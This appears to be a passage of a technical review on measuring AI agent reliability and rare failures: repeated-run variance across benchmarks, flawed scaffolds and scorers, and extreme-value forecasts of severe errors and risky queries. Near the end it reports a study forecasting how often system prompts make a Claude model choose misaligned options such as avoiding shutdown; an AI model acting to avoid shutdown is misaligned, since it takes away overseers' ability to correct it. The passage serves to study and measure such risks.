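The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in seven runs out of ten, 21 of the 252 possible selections of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8.3%. Raising the observed 70% to the fifth power would give 16.8%, and this method overestimates pass^5 on average. Pass^k has to be estimated for each task before averaging over tasks. Raising an overall success rate of 50% to the eighth power gives 0.4% for both agents, which is badly wrong for the specialist.

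### Eight models on ComtradeBench

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines worst cases as well as averages. In ComtradeBench, the researchers' own benchmark, an agent must download trade records page by page from a simulated data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records.

The service fails differently in each of the five tasks: it sends duplicate rows, rejects requests because the agent sends them too often, reports a server error, changes what is on its pages between requests, or combines rejections with duplicates. Here the seed determines the data and the faults. Every model ran the same ten seeds per task, for 50 runs per model. Each new seed creates a new version of the task, so variation in the results reflects both the agent's inconsistency and small differences between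 versions.

The score, F1, combines the share of submitted rows that are correct with the share of true records that the agent found. An agent that submits only correct rows but finds 70% of the records scores 0.824.

| Model | Mean | Worst run | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.000 | 0.720 |
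| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.000 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last column is the CVaR at 20%. GPT-5 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same mean, but GPT-5 has a lower CVaR and failed completely in its worst run. GPT-5 also scored at least 0.9 more often, in 72% of its runs compared with 60% of Haiku's.

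GPT-5's CVaR was lower than Haiku's because of a single run. On the task with mixed faults, GPT-5 scored 1 six times, 0.81 three times and 0 once. If the failed run had scored 0.81 or better, like the other nine, GPT-5's CVaR would have been 0.801, slightly above Haiku's. One total failure in 50 runs is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.05% to 10.6%, and Haiku's record of none in 50 is compatible with any rate up to about 7%. These runs show that GPT-5 sometimes fails completely, but not that Haiku is less likely to do so.

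The CVaR figures also mix unsteadiness with difficulty. Each task supplies a fifth of the runs, so the worst fifth can be all the runs of the hardest task. Haiku's ten worst runs are its ten runs on the task with shifting pages, where it scored 0.80 nine times and 0.787 once. It missed about a third of the records every time, which is a consistent weakness. To measure how much chance affects an agent, a tester has to compare runs of the same task. On the mixed task, GPT-5 averaged 0.844, including its one zero, and Haiku scored 0.824 in all ten runs.

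The zeros at the bottom of the table have yet another cause. The test required models to write out every cleaned record in their final submission. Llama could fetch most of the data but then submitted nothing, and Qwen never made a valid submission. Zhang and colleagues left out a sixth task for a similar reason. Its 750 records would not fit within the permitted submission length, so even a perfect agent could not have scored above 0.46.

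### The cause of GPT-4o's two clusters

GPT-4o's zeros all come from the task with duplicate rows, where it scored 1 in four runs and 0 in six. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues ran that task 30 more times and kept the full record of each run. Fourteen of these runs scored 1 and the other sixteen scored 0.

In every run, GPT-4o first asked for page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. The service returned an error with the same "retry" flag that it attaches to temporary faults. In the 14 successful runs, GPT-4o asked for page 1 after three or four errors, then fetched all the data and submitted exactly the 25 correct records. In the 16 failed runs, it repeated the request for page 0 between four and nine times, then submitted an empty file with a truthful note that it could not fetch the data.

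Page 0 does not exist, so a run could succeed only if GPT-4o changed the page number. Nothing else went wrong in any run. Whenever GPT-4o had data, it removed the duplicates perfectly, which is what the task was designed to test. Its mean score of 0.4 therefore measures how often it stopped following bad advice from an error message. A developer could probably remove the lower cluster of scores by correcting the flag or by mentioning in the instructions that pages start at 1.

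This is the kind of evidence that Flash-Lite's collapse under two prompt templates lacks.

### A scaffold that made seven models identical

ComtradeBench's original leaderboard did not show these differences. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model got 96.8. The original scaffold retried failed requests, handled pagination, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model almost nothing to decide.

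The original scorer had a separate fault in that it checked only a submission's form, for example whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had stated, and never compared the records with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues gave it three prepared submissions. The correct records and a set of invented records both scored 0.987, and an empty file scored 0.648.

To separate the effects of the scaffold and the scorer, the researchers ran seven models on the duplicates task with five seeds, using both the original scaffold and a minimal one that left every decision to the model. They marked each submission with both the old scorer and F1. With the original scaffold, every model got 0.987 from the old scorer and an F1 of 1. The table gives the scores with the minimal scaffold.

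| Model | F1 | Old scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files for each seed, so no scorer could have told them apart. With the minimal scaffold, the old scorer separated them, but often wrongly. It gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 different marks for equally perfect work, and gave Llama more than half the marks for submissions without a single correct record.

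Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that the scaffold alone was enough to hide every difference, and that the scorer would have distorted the differences once they appeared. This is narrower than their own description of the two faults as masking each other.

The original scaffold is a sensible way to build a product for anyone who just needs the records, although it made the benchmark useless for comparing models. With it, even GPT-4o mini and Llama returned perfect data, and GPT-4o no longer had trouble with page 0.

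Scaffolds also matter on benchmarks with sound scorers. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated customer, and the scorer checks the final state of the company's database. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 15 of its retail tasks with each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. GPT-4o solved 10 tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in an identical repeat, so chance could account for much of the gap between GPT-4o's scores.

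Bjarnason and colleagues found a much clearer effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software projects. An agent solves a task if its repair passes the project's automated tests. The researchers tested three open models with two scaffolds: their own minimal nano-agent and the more feature-rich R2E-Gym. With the developers' recommended randomness settings, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it with R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% and 34.4%. Devstral's lead was therefore 32 points with nano-agent and half a point with R2E-Gym. Each solve rate is an average over ten runs.

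### Steady totals and unsteady tasks

The same experiment provides one of the largest records of repeated agent runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of model and scaffold ten times at the recommended setting and ten times with random word choice switched off, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Across these sets of ten runs, the gap between the best and worst totals ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8.

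Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run of each version. At the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer needs about nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement at the 5% significance level, and 36 runs of each to detect a one-point improvement.

A user who cares about a particular task faces far more uncertainty than these totals show. The table compares DeepSWE-preview's results using R2E-Gym to those of two imaginary agents that also average 34.4%.

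| | Same chance on every task | DeepSWE-preview | Always or never solves a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in all of five attempts | 0.5% | 15.5% | 34.4% |
| Solved in at least one of five | 87.9% | 52.9% | 34.4% |

The real agent lies between the two extremes. On about 37% of the tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures. The total changes little between runs because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. If each of the 500 tasks had the same 34.4% chance of success, the totals would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation is lower, at 1.5 points, because many tasks have nearly the same outcome in every run.

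A standard test found no significant departure from a normal distribution in 11 of the 12 sets of ten totals. With only ten totals per set, the test could easily miss a departure, but the sum of 500 task results should be roughly normal even if many of the tasks are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. A tester who looks for collapses in the totals of complete runs will therefore usually miss collapses on single tasks.

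Devstral 2 was more consistent with nano-agent. It solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one, so about 27% had mixed results.

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the texts of the runs to find where they diverged. In one case, the model Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. Two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). The model then planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check Django's source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

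This happened with random token selection switched off. Even then, tiny rounding differences in arithmetic can change which token the model rates as most likely. Turning off the randomness made runs diverge later but didn't prevent it, and the totals varied about as much as before. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral 2's barely changed.

### Vague instructions and long conversations

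OSWorld is a benchmark that tests agents on everyday tasks in ordinary desktop programs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-5 with their scaffold Agent S3 and ran the agent ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a single demonstration of one of these tasks could lead a buyer to overestimate or underestimate the agent's reliability.

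They then looked for the causes, using three attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in all three.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to what the agent sees | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, without an explanation | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
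| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Cosmetic changes lowered all three figures, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 the most. The researchers wrote these instructions by consulting the program that scores the tasks and spelling out what it would accept. In some of the original failures, the agent may therefore have interpreted a vague request reasonably, but in a way the program rejected. An agent that chooses at random between two reasonable interpretations, only one of which the program accepts, will seem unreliable even if it carries out both perfectly.

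In the retries, a simulated user was told by the scorer when an attempt had failed and, in the last row, also explained what was missing. Real users can do this only if they notice the failure. The gain for Kimi K2.5, from 35.7% to 63.4%, is an estimate of how much good feedback could help, not of how well the agent does unaided.

Switching off random word choice had mixed effects here too. Among three smaller open models, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL 8B.

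Extra messages helped these agents because they corrected a mistake, but in an earlier study they lowered chat models' performance because they supplied the task in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into parts and had a simulated user reveal one part at a time. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

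"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" ran each instruction repeatedly to find out why models score lower when an instruction is spread over several turns instead of given all at once. It defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores, roughly what it can do on a good run, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by only about 15%, while unreliability more than doubled. The loss therefore came mostly from conversations that went wrong, and much less from a decline in what the models could do on a good run.

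The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is a good measure of broad variation, but it can miss a rare collapse. If Model A's ten scores from the mathematical section, nine of 83 and one of 53, came from ten runs, R's default method would put the 10th percentile at 80 and the 90th at 83, a gap of three points. Model B, with five scores of 89 and five of 71, has a gap of 18, so by this measure Model A looks six times as reliable despite its 30-point collapse.

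### A consistency score for fifteen models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy and to track both over time. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the τ-bench airline set, reduced from 50 tasks to 26 because an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of them.

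Each agent attempted each task five times. If it succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, the consistency for that task is

$$(2p-1)^2,$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task counts 1 if all five attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent with an even chance on every task would average 0.2 and not zero, because five coin flips seldom split as evenly as possible and sometimes all agree.

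An early version of the outcome consistency formula mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which announced that version, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The corrected scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which also covers newer models, range from 55% to 87%.

The formula gives consistent failure as high a score as consistent success. The least accurate agent in the tracker solved 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that solved 50.3% has the lowest consistency, 0.55. Faults in a test can also raise the score. The researchers found that their GAIA scaffold had failed on every spreadsheet task because a software component was missing. Five identical failures would count as perfect consistency. They also found that agents could access the correct answers in a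 stored file and on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. They fixed these problems for the final version.

Outcome consistency is one ingredient of an overall reliability score, which is the plain average of three parts:

- Consistency also covers how much the agent's actions and its use of time and money vary between attempts.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. The agent gives a confidence between 0 and 1 after each task, and the score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that figure and the outcome.
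- Robustness is the accuracy that remains when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions have a new wording, as a share of ordinary accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues measured a fourth part, safety, but left it out of the average. It covers violations such as a wrong refund or a change the customer did not request. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes the most serious harm in 1% would score 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, that harm would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues describe safety violations as "a tail phenomenon" and treat any decline in safety as a separate reason not to deploy an agent.

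Reporting safety separately keeps the other scores from hiding a rare disaster, but the safety score is itself an average. The most severe violations have a weight of 1 and the mildest 0.25, so the score is 0.99 whether 1% of tasks have the most severe violations or 4% have the mildest. Users worried about disasters need the counts for each level of severity. Rabanser and colleagues chart these for τ-bench, where incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation and severe cases were rare. GPT-4o judged the violations, so the counts include any errors it made.

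Their main conclusion is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while reliability improved only a little. The first version covered models released up to January 2026. The final version adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. According to Princeton, reliability again improved slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The finding therefore held until mid-2026. The tracker doesn't cover later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which FDE-Gym included.

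Accuracy and reliability are also closely linked in the tracker's figures, which combine both benchmarks. Their rank correlation across the 15 agents is about 0.88, and the four most accurate agents have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. Reliability covers a narrower range (0.69 to 0.87) than accuracy (16.7% to 80.0%), but the two scales are not equivalent. Robustness, which counts toward reliability, is a ratio, so even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 on it, which left the overall reliability score less room to rise.

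Most of the differences in reliability come from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency ranges only from 0.69 to 0.84. Better agents have mainly improved at estimating how likely they are to have succeeded, and less at doing the same thing on each run. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to approach a task.

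### The number of runs

The worst run's score is the least stable number in these studies. It can only stay the same or fall as a tester adds runs, like the lowest score across phrasings in the prompt experiments. If an agent fails completely in 2% of runs, a tester has an 18% chance of seeing a zero in ten runs and a 98% chance in 200, so two testers who do different numbers of runs could report very different worst scores for the same agent. Worst scores are comparable only between agents with the same number of runs, as in ComtradeBench.

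For a fixed $k$, by contrast, more runs make the estimate of pass^k more precise without raising or lowering it on average. The estimate assumes that attempts are independent. In daily use, a faulty database or a changed website can make many attempts fail together, and then the chance that all of them succeed is not the product of their separate chances.

Most of these studies ran each task three to ten times, which is enough to show that agents are often inconsistent but not enough to show that an agent is dependable. An agent that succeeds in all five of five attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that an agent succeeds on a task at least 99% of the time requires 299 successes in a row, the same number of clean results needed to rule out a collapse that affects 1% of scenarios.

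## Fitted tails and forecasts of rare failures

To show with 95% confidence that a failure affects less than one case in a million, a tester needs about three million results with no failures. Even at a rate of one in a million, a model that answers billions of queries a day would fail thousands of times a day. A tester who cannot collect millions of results has to assume that the tail continues in some regular way beyond the worst observed scores, and use those scores to estimate its shape.

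### The generalised Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind estimates of the hundred-year flood, supplies such an assumption. It is usually set out for scores where higher is worse, such as toxicity or the severity of an error, so the bad tail is the upper one. The analyst chooses a high threshold $u$, discards every score below it and looks at how far the others exceed it. Under mild conditions, the excesses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the scores look like. The chance that a score $S$ above the threshold exceeds it by more than $y$ is then

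$$P(S-u>y\mid S>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ stretches or shrinks the whole tail, and the tail index $\xi$ determines its shape. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy in the strict sense. If $\xi$ is negative, the scores have an upper limit $\sigma/|\xi|$ above the threshold.

The table shows how much $\xi$ affects the distance that scores reach above the threshold. It gives this distance at three frequencies, assuming that 5% of scores exceed the threshold and that $\sigma$ is 1.

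| Frequency | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score in 100 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| One in 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| One in a million | 4.4 | 10.8 | 38.5 |

A test with 1,000 scores has only 50 above the threshold, so the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.14. That is too large to tell neighbouring columns apart reliably, yet the one-in-a-million levels in the outer columns differ by a factor of almost nine.

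The threshold has to be high enough to exclude ordinary scores, which the theory does not cover, but low enough to leave enough scores for estimation. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) suggests keeping about the top 1%. It also points out that a neural network's errors typically have an upper limit, so $\xi$ should be negative, but that the classical estimation methods often return zero or more.

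### ERRORQUAKE and the slope of error severity

An error rate counts a slightly wrong date and an invented court ruling equally. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and scored each answer for severity from 0 to 4, in half-point steps. A score of 1 means a minor imprecision, 2 a moderate error, 3 a wrong central claim and 4 a largely invented answer. Other language models did the scoring, usually two per answer.

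Seismologists describe earthquakes with a rule that the number of events falls by a constant factor with each step up in magnitude. Wang fits the same rule to errors:

$$\log_{10}N(M\ge m)=a-bm,$$

where $N(M\ge m)$ is the number of errors of severity $m$ or more. A small slope $b$ means that severe errors are not much rarer than mild ones. Wang calls such tails heavy but acknowledges that the strict definition can't apply to a scale that ends at 4. The rule is in any case exponential, so it corresponds to a tail index of zero, and $b$ plays the part of the scale.

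DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B are Wang's clearest example. Both have an error rate of 0.586, but their slopes are 0.655 and 1.122. With each extra point of severity, errors become about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. From this, a reader would expect DeepSeek to make severe errors far more often than Ministral.

Wang's table of expected failures lists 4,261 errors per million queries at severity 3 or above for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. These rates come from an earlier run of about 4,000 questions, in which 17 of each model's answers were that severe. At severity 2.5 or above, Ministral made 73 errors and DeepSeek made 44.

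The slopes differ so much because Wang's program estimated them over different parts of the scale. For each model, it picks the cutoff above which an exponential curve fits best and ignores milder errors. The cutoff was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. With a cutoff of 2.5 for both, the counts in the table give slopes of 0.93 and 1.12, a gap about as large as its standard error. With a cutoff of 0.5, Ministral's slope is 0.534, so it has the heavier tail of the two.

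The same problem affects a broader conclusion. Among the 14 models that use all their parameters for every word, larger ones seemed to have heavier tails, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and slope. When Wang set the cutoff at 1.5 for every model, the correlation became +0.84. Wang interprets both results as real: larger models make fewer small slips, but a larger share of their remaining errors are severe. Even if this is right, a user should not conclude that the larger models are riskier. Seed-OSS-36B had the heaviest tail in the earlier run and about 6,000 errors per million at severity 3 or above, while Llama 3.2 3B had a much steeper slope and about 53,000. (The second judge failed often on some small models, so their rates are less certain.)

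Wang's main finding is that 85 of the 210 pairs of models have error rates within five points but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. That count uses "human-consensus scoring", and it falls to 31 with the model judges alone. The human study that Wang describes had three raters and covered 519 answers from 15 models, about 35 per model. Fifteen models form only 105 pairs, and 35 answers are too few for narrow intervals. Even the lowest and highest slopes in the human study, 0.72 and 1.27, would have overlapping intervals at that sample size.

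Wang also refers to human scoring of 186,521 answers, but the cited appendix compares the 4,000- and 10,000-question versions of the benchmark and doesn't describe this scoring. The two slopes in the DeepSeek and Ministral example match the table of model judges' scores. Until Wang explains how the human scoring was done, 31 pairs is the safer count, but it depends on the cutoff and falls to two with a common cutoff of 3.

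The judges often rate answers as worse than they are. An expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0 and considered a third of them correct or nearly so. In a separate pilot with 100 answers, the expert agreed with only two of the judges' eleven scores of 2.5 or more.

Wang also tested whether the slope can predict severe errors, and reported that the test failed. Wang used the slope of each model's errors on easy questions to forecast how many errors of severity 3 or above the model would make on hard ones. The rank correlation between forecasts and results was 0.44, below the target of 0.75 set in advance. Only four of the 21 forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number, and 17 were too low. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. The slope describes how errors divide between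 mild and severe, so it cannot predict this increase.

Direct counts are better evidence for scoring severity. Wang counted errors at severity 3 or above in pairs of models with similar error rates, and 58 pairs differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had error rates of 0.607 and 0.592, but about 9,750 and 3,250 such errors per million. This comparison needs no fitted curve or cutoff below 3, although it still relies on the judges. The largest difference in the table is a factor of 3.5, although Wang describes the differences at similar error rates as an order of magnitude.

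### Five checks and three false positives

A reversal caused by the cutoff is one of the errors that Zhou set out to prevent. Zhou asked whether the tail index can distinguish two models that have the same mean and the same average over the worst tenth of answers (the CVaR). Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five checks for any such comparison:

1. The means must be practically equal. The 95% confidence interval for their difference has to lie entirely within a narrow band, which is stricter than merely failing to find a difference.
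2. The averages over the worst tenth must be practically equal in the same sense.
3. Each model needs at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. A goodness-of-fit test must not reject the generalised Pareto distribution.
5. The estimate of $\xi$ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentile points.

Even when a pair passes all five, its tail shapes count as different only if the confidence intervals for $\xi$ do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. Zhou applied the rules to four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model continued 30,000 text openings, and the Detoxify classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

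The first false positive came from a small sample. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy whose inputs contained random noise. The estimates of $\xi$ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject either fit. But only 100 scores were above each threshold, so the difference had a standard error of about 0.25. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The intervals in the pilot overlapped widely, so a careful analyst would have been suspicious even without the third check. Someone who compared only the two estimates would have reported a large effect.

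The second was that toxicity scores, which pile up just below 1, appeared to have heavy tails. Detoxify scored an invented violent threat, a football supporter's rant and a quoted argument between 0.995 and 0.998, although the texts have little in common. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates of $\xi$ for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits. For Mistral-Nemo, moving the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, about the value for scores spread evenly up to a fixed limit. Of its scores above that threshold, 14% were higher than 0.9.

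On the log-odds scale, the estimates at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits passed the test. Zhou attributes the heavy-tail estimates to the ceiling at 1, but the probability scale also contributes to them below the ceiling. Each step of 1 in log-odds multiplies a small probability by about 2.7, so an exponential tail in log-odds looks heavy in probabilities until the scores approach 1.

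The third false positive appeared at only one threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the log-odds scale at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B passed the first four checks, and their tail indices differed by 0.14, with non-overlapping intervals. No pair did so at the other four thresholds. The fifth check rejected the result because Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 when the threshold shifted by two percentile points, which an analyst who tried only the 97th percentile would not have seen.

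Zhou also derives the number of scores each model needs above the threshold:

$$n\ge\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}.$$

Here $\Delta\xi$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the two $z$ values depend on the tolerated risks of a false alarm and a miss. At the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, $2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2$ is 15.7. Detecting a difference of 0.10 near $\xi=0$ then requires 1,570 scores above the threshold, or 31,400 answers if the threshold keeps the top 5%. Halving the difference quadruples both numbers. Zhou's actual rule needs more data than this. In a simulation with about as many scores as the formula requires, it detected a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time.

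Zhou found no pair of models that differed only in tail shape, but this is weak evidence that no such pairs exist. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B were close enough in both averages to be comparable, and their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10. The final comparison also used the 99th percentile, which leaves about 300 of the 30,000 scores, fewer than the 500 required by the third check. By Zhou's own formula, 300 scores are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 or more. The fifth check, as defined, also cannot work at the 99th percentile, because no threshold exists two percentile points higher.

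Zhou detected no effect but says this does not prove there is none, and recommends the checks more than the finding. A second score, based on how surprising another model found the same texts, was left out of the comparison because the goodness-of-fit test rejected every fit. The highest-scoring texts by this measure included fragments of computer code and website boilerplate, so the tail mixed different kinds of text.

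### Forecasting the riskiest query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, applied the same theory to queries instead of answers. They wanted to know whether a behaviour that never appeared in a test of 1,000 queries would appear among 100,000. The table compares the three approaches.

| | Wang | Zhou | Jones and colleagues |
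|---|---|---|---|
| One data point | Severity of one wrong answer | Toxicity of one answer | Chance that one query produces the behaviour |
| Estimate | How fast errors thin out as severity rises (b) | How the tail decays beyond a threshold (ξ) | The highest chance among many more queries |
| Left out | How often the model errs | How much of the distribution is in the tail | How much harm the behaviour does |

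A model can therefore look safe by its severity slope and dangerous by its riskiest query. For example, nearly all its errors may be mild, which can make the slope steep, while one unusual wording produces dangerous instructions nine times in ten.

An elicitation probability is the chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. A single answer reveals only whether the behaviour occurred that time. The probability also distinguishes a query that produces it once in a thousand attempts from one that produces it once in a billion. The forecast has four steps:

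1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the test set.
2. Each probability is converted to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit, which avoids the ceiling that spoiled Zhou's first fits.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. A straight line $\log(\text{share})=a\psi+b$ is then fitted to the ten points.
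4. The line is extended to a share of one in $n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use. The forecast score is $-(\log n+b)/a$, which the tester converts back to a probability.

A straight line here means that the scores have an exponential tail, with $\xi=0$.

Suppose the line passes through a probability of one in a million for the riskiest query in 100, and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. The natural logarithm of the probability goes from −13.8 to −9.2, shrinking by a third in magnitude. Because the line is straight on the transformed scale, the logarithm shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability for the riskiest query is therefore about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

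In the main experiments, a language model wrote up to 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 topics. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would give one particular answer to a request, which takes far less computation than sampling thousands of replies. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

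The straight-line method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. The comparison method was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, so ordinary queries determined its forecast of the extreme ones. The straight-line method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 1.3 to 2.3 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000.

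The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so both are biased.

The probability of one fixed answer leaves out replies that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. When no test query had produced the term more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. They also generated about 100,000 ordinary system prompts and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest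 probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit.

All these results assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. This was true by construction in the experiments, but it may not hold in real use, where users change their habits and attackers adapt to what works. The largest deployment in the main forecasts was only 900 times the size of the test, so forecasting from thousands of queries to billions remains untested.

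### A test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They calculated the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The eleven models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

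The forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast (median over 200 random draws). Both extremes came from Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, but the error did not rise steadily with model size in either family. This test was harsher than the original because each forecast used only 44 prompts.

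Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the error to noise, since even a perfectly straight tail produces ten slightly irregular points. The usual way of assigning frequencies to those points also tends to push the forecast up, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature is another source of error, because the forecast can be too high or too low if the true tail bends away from the line.

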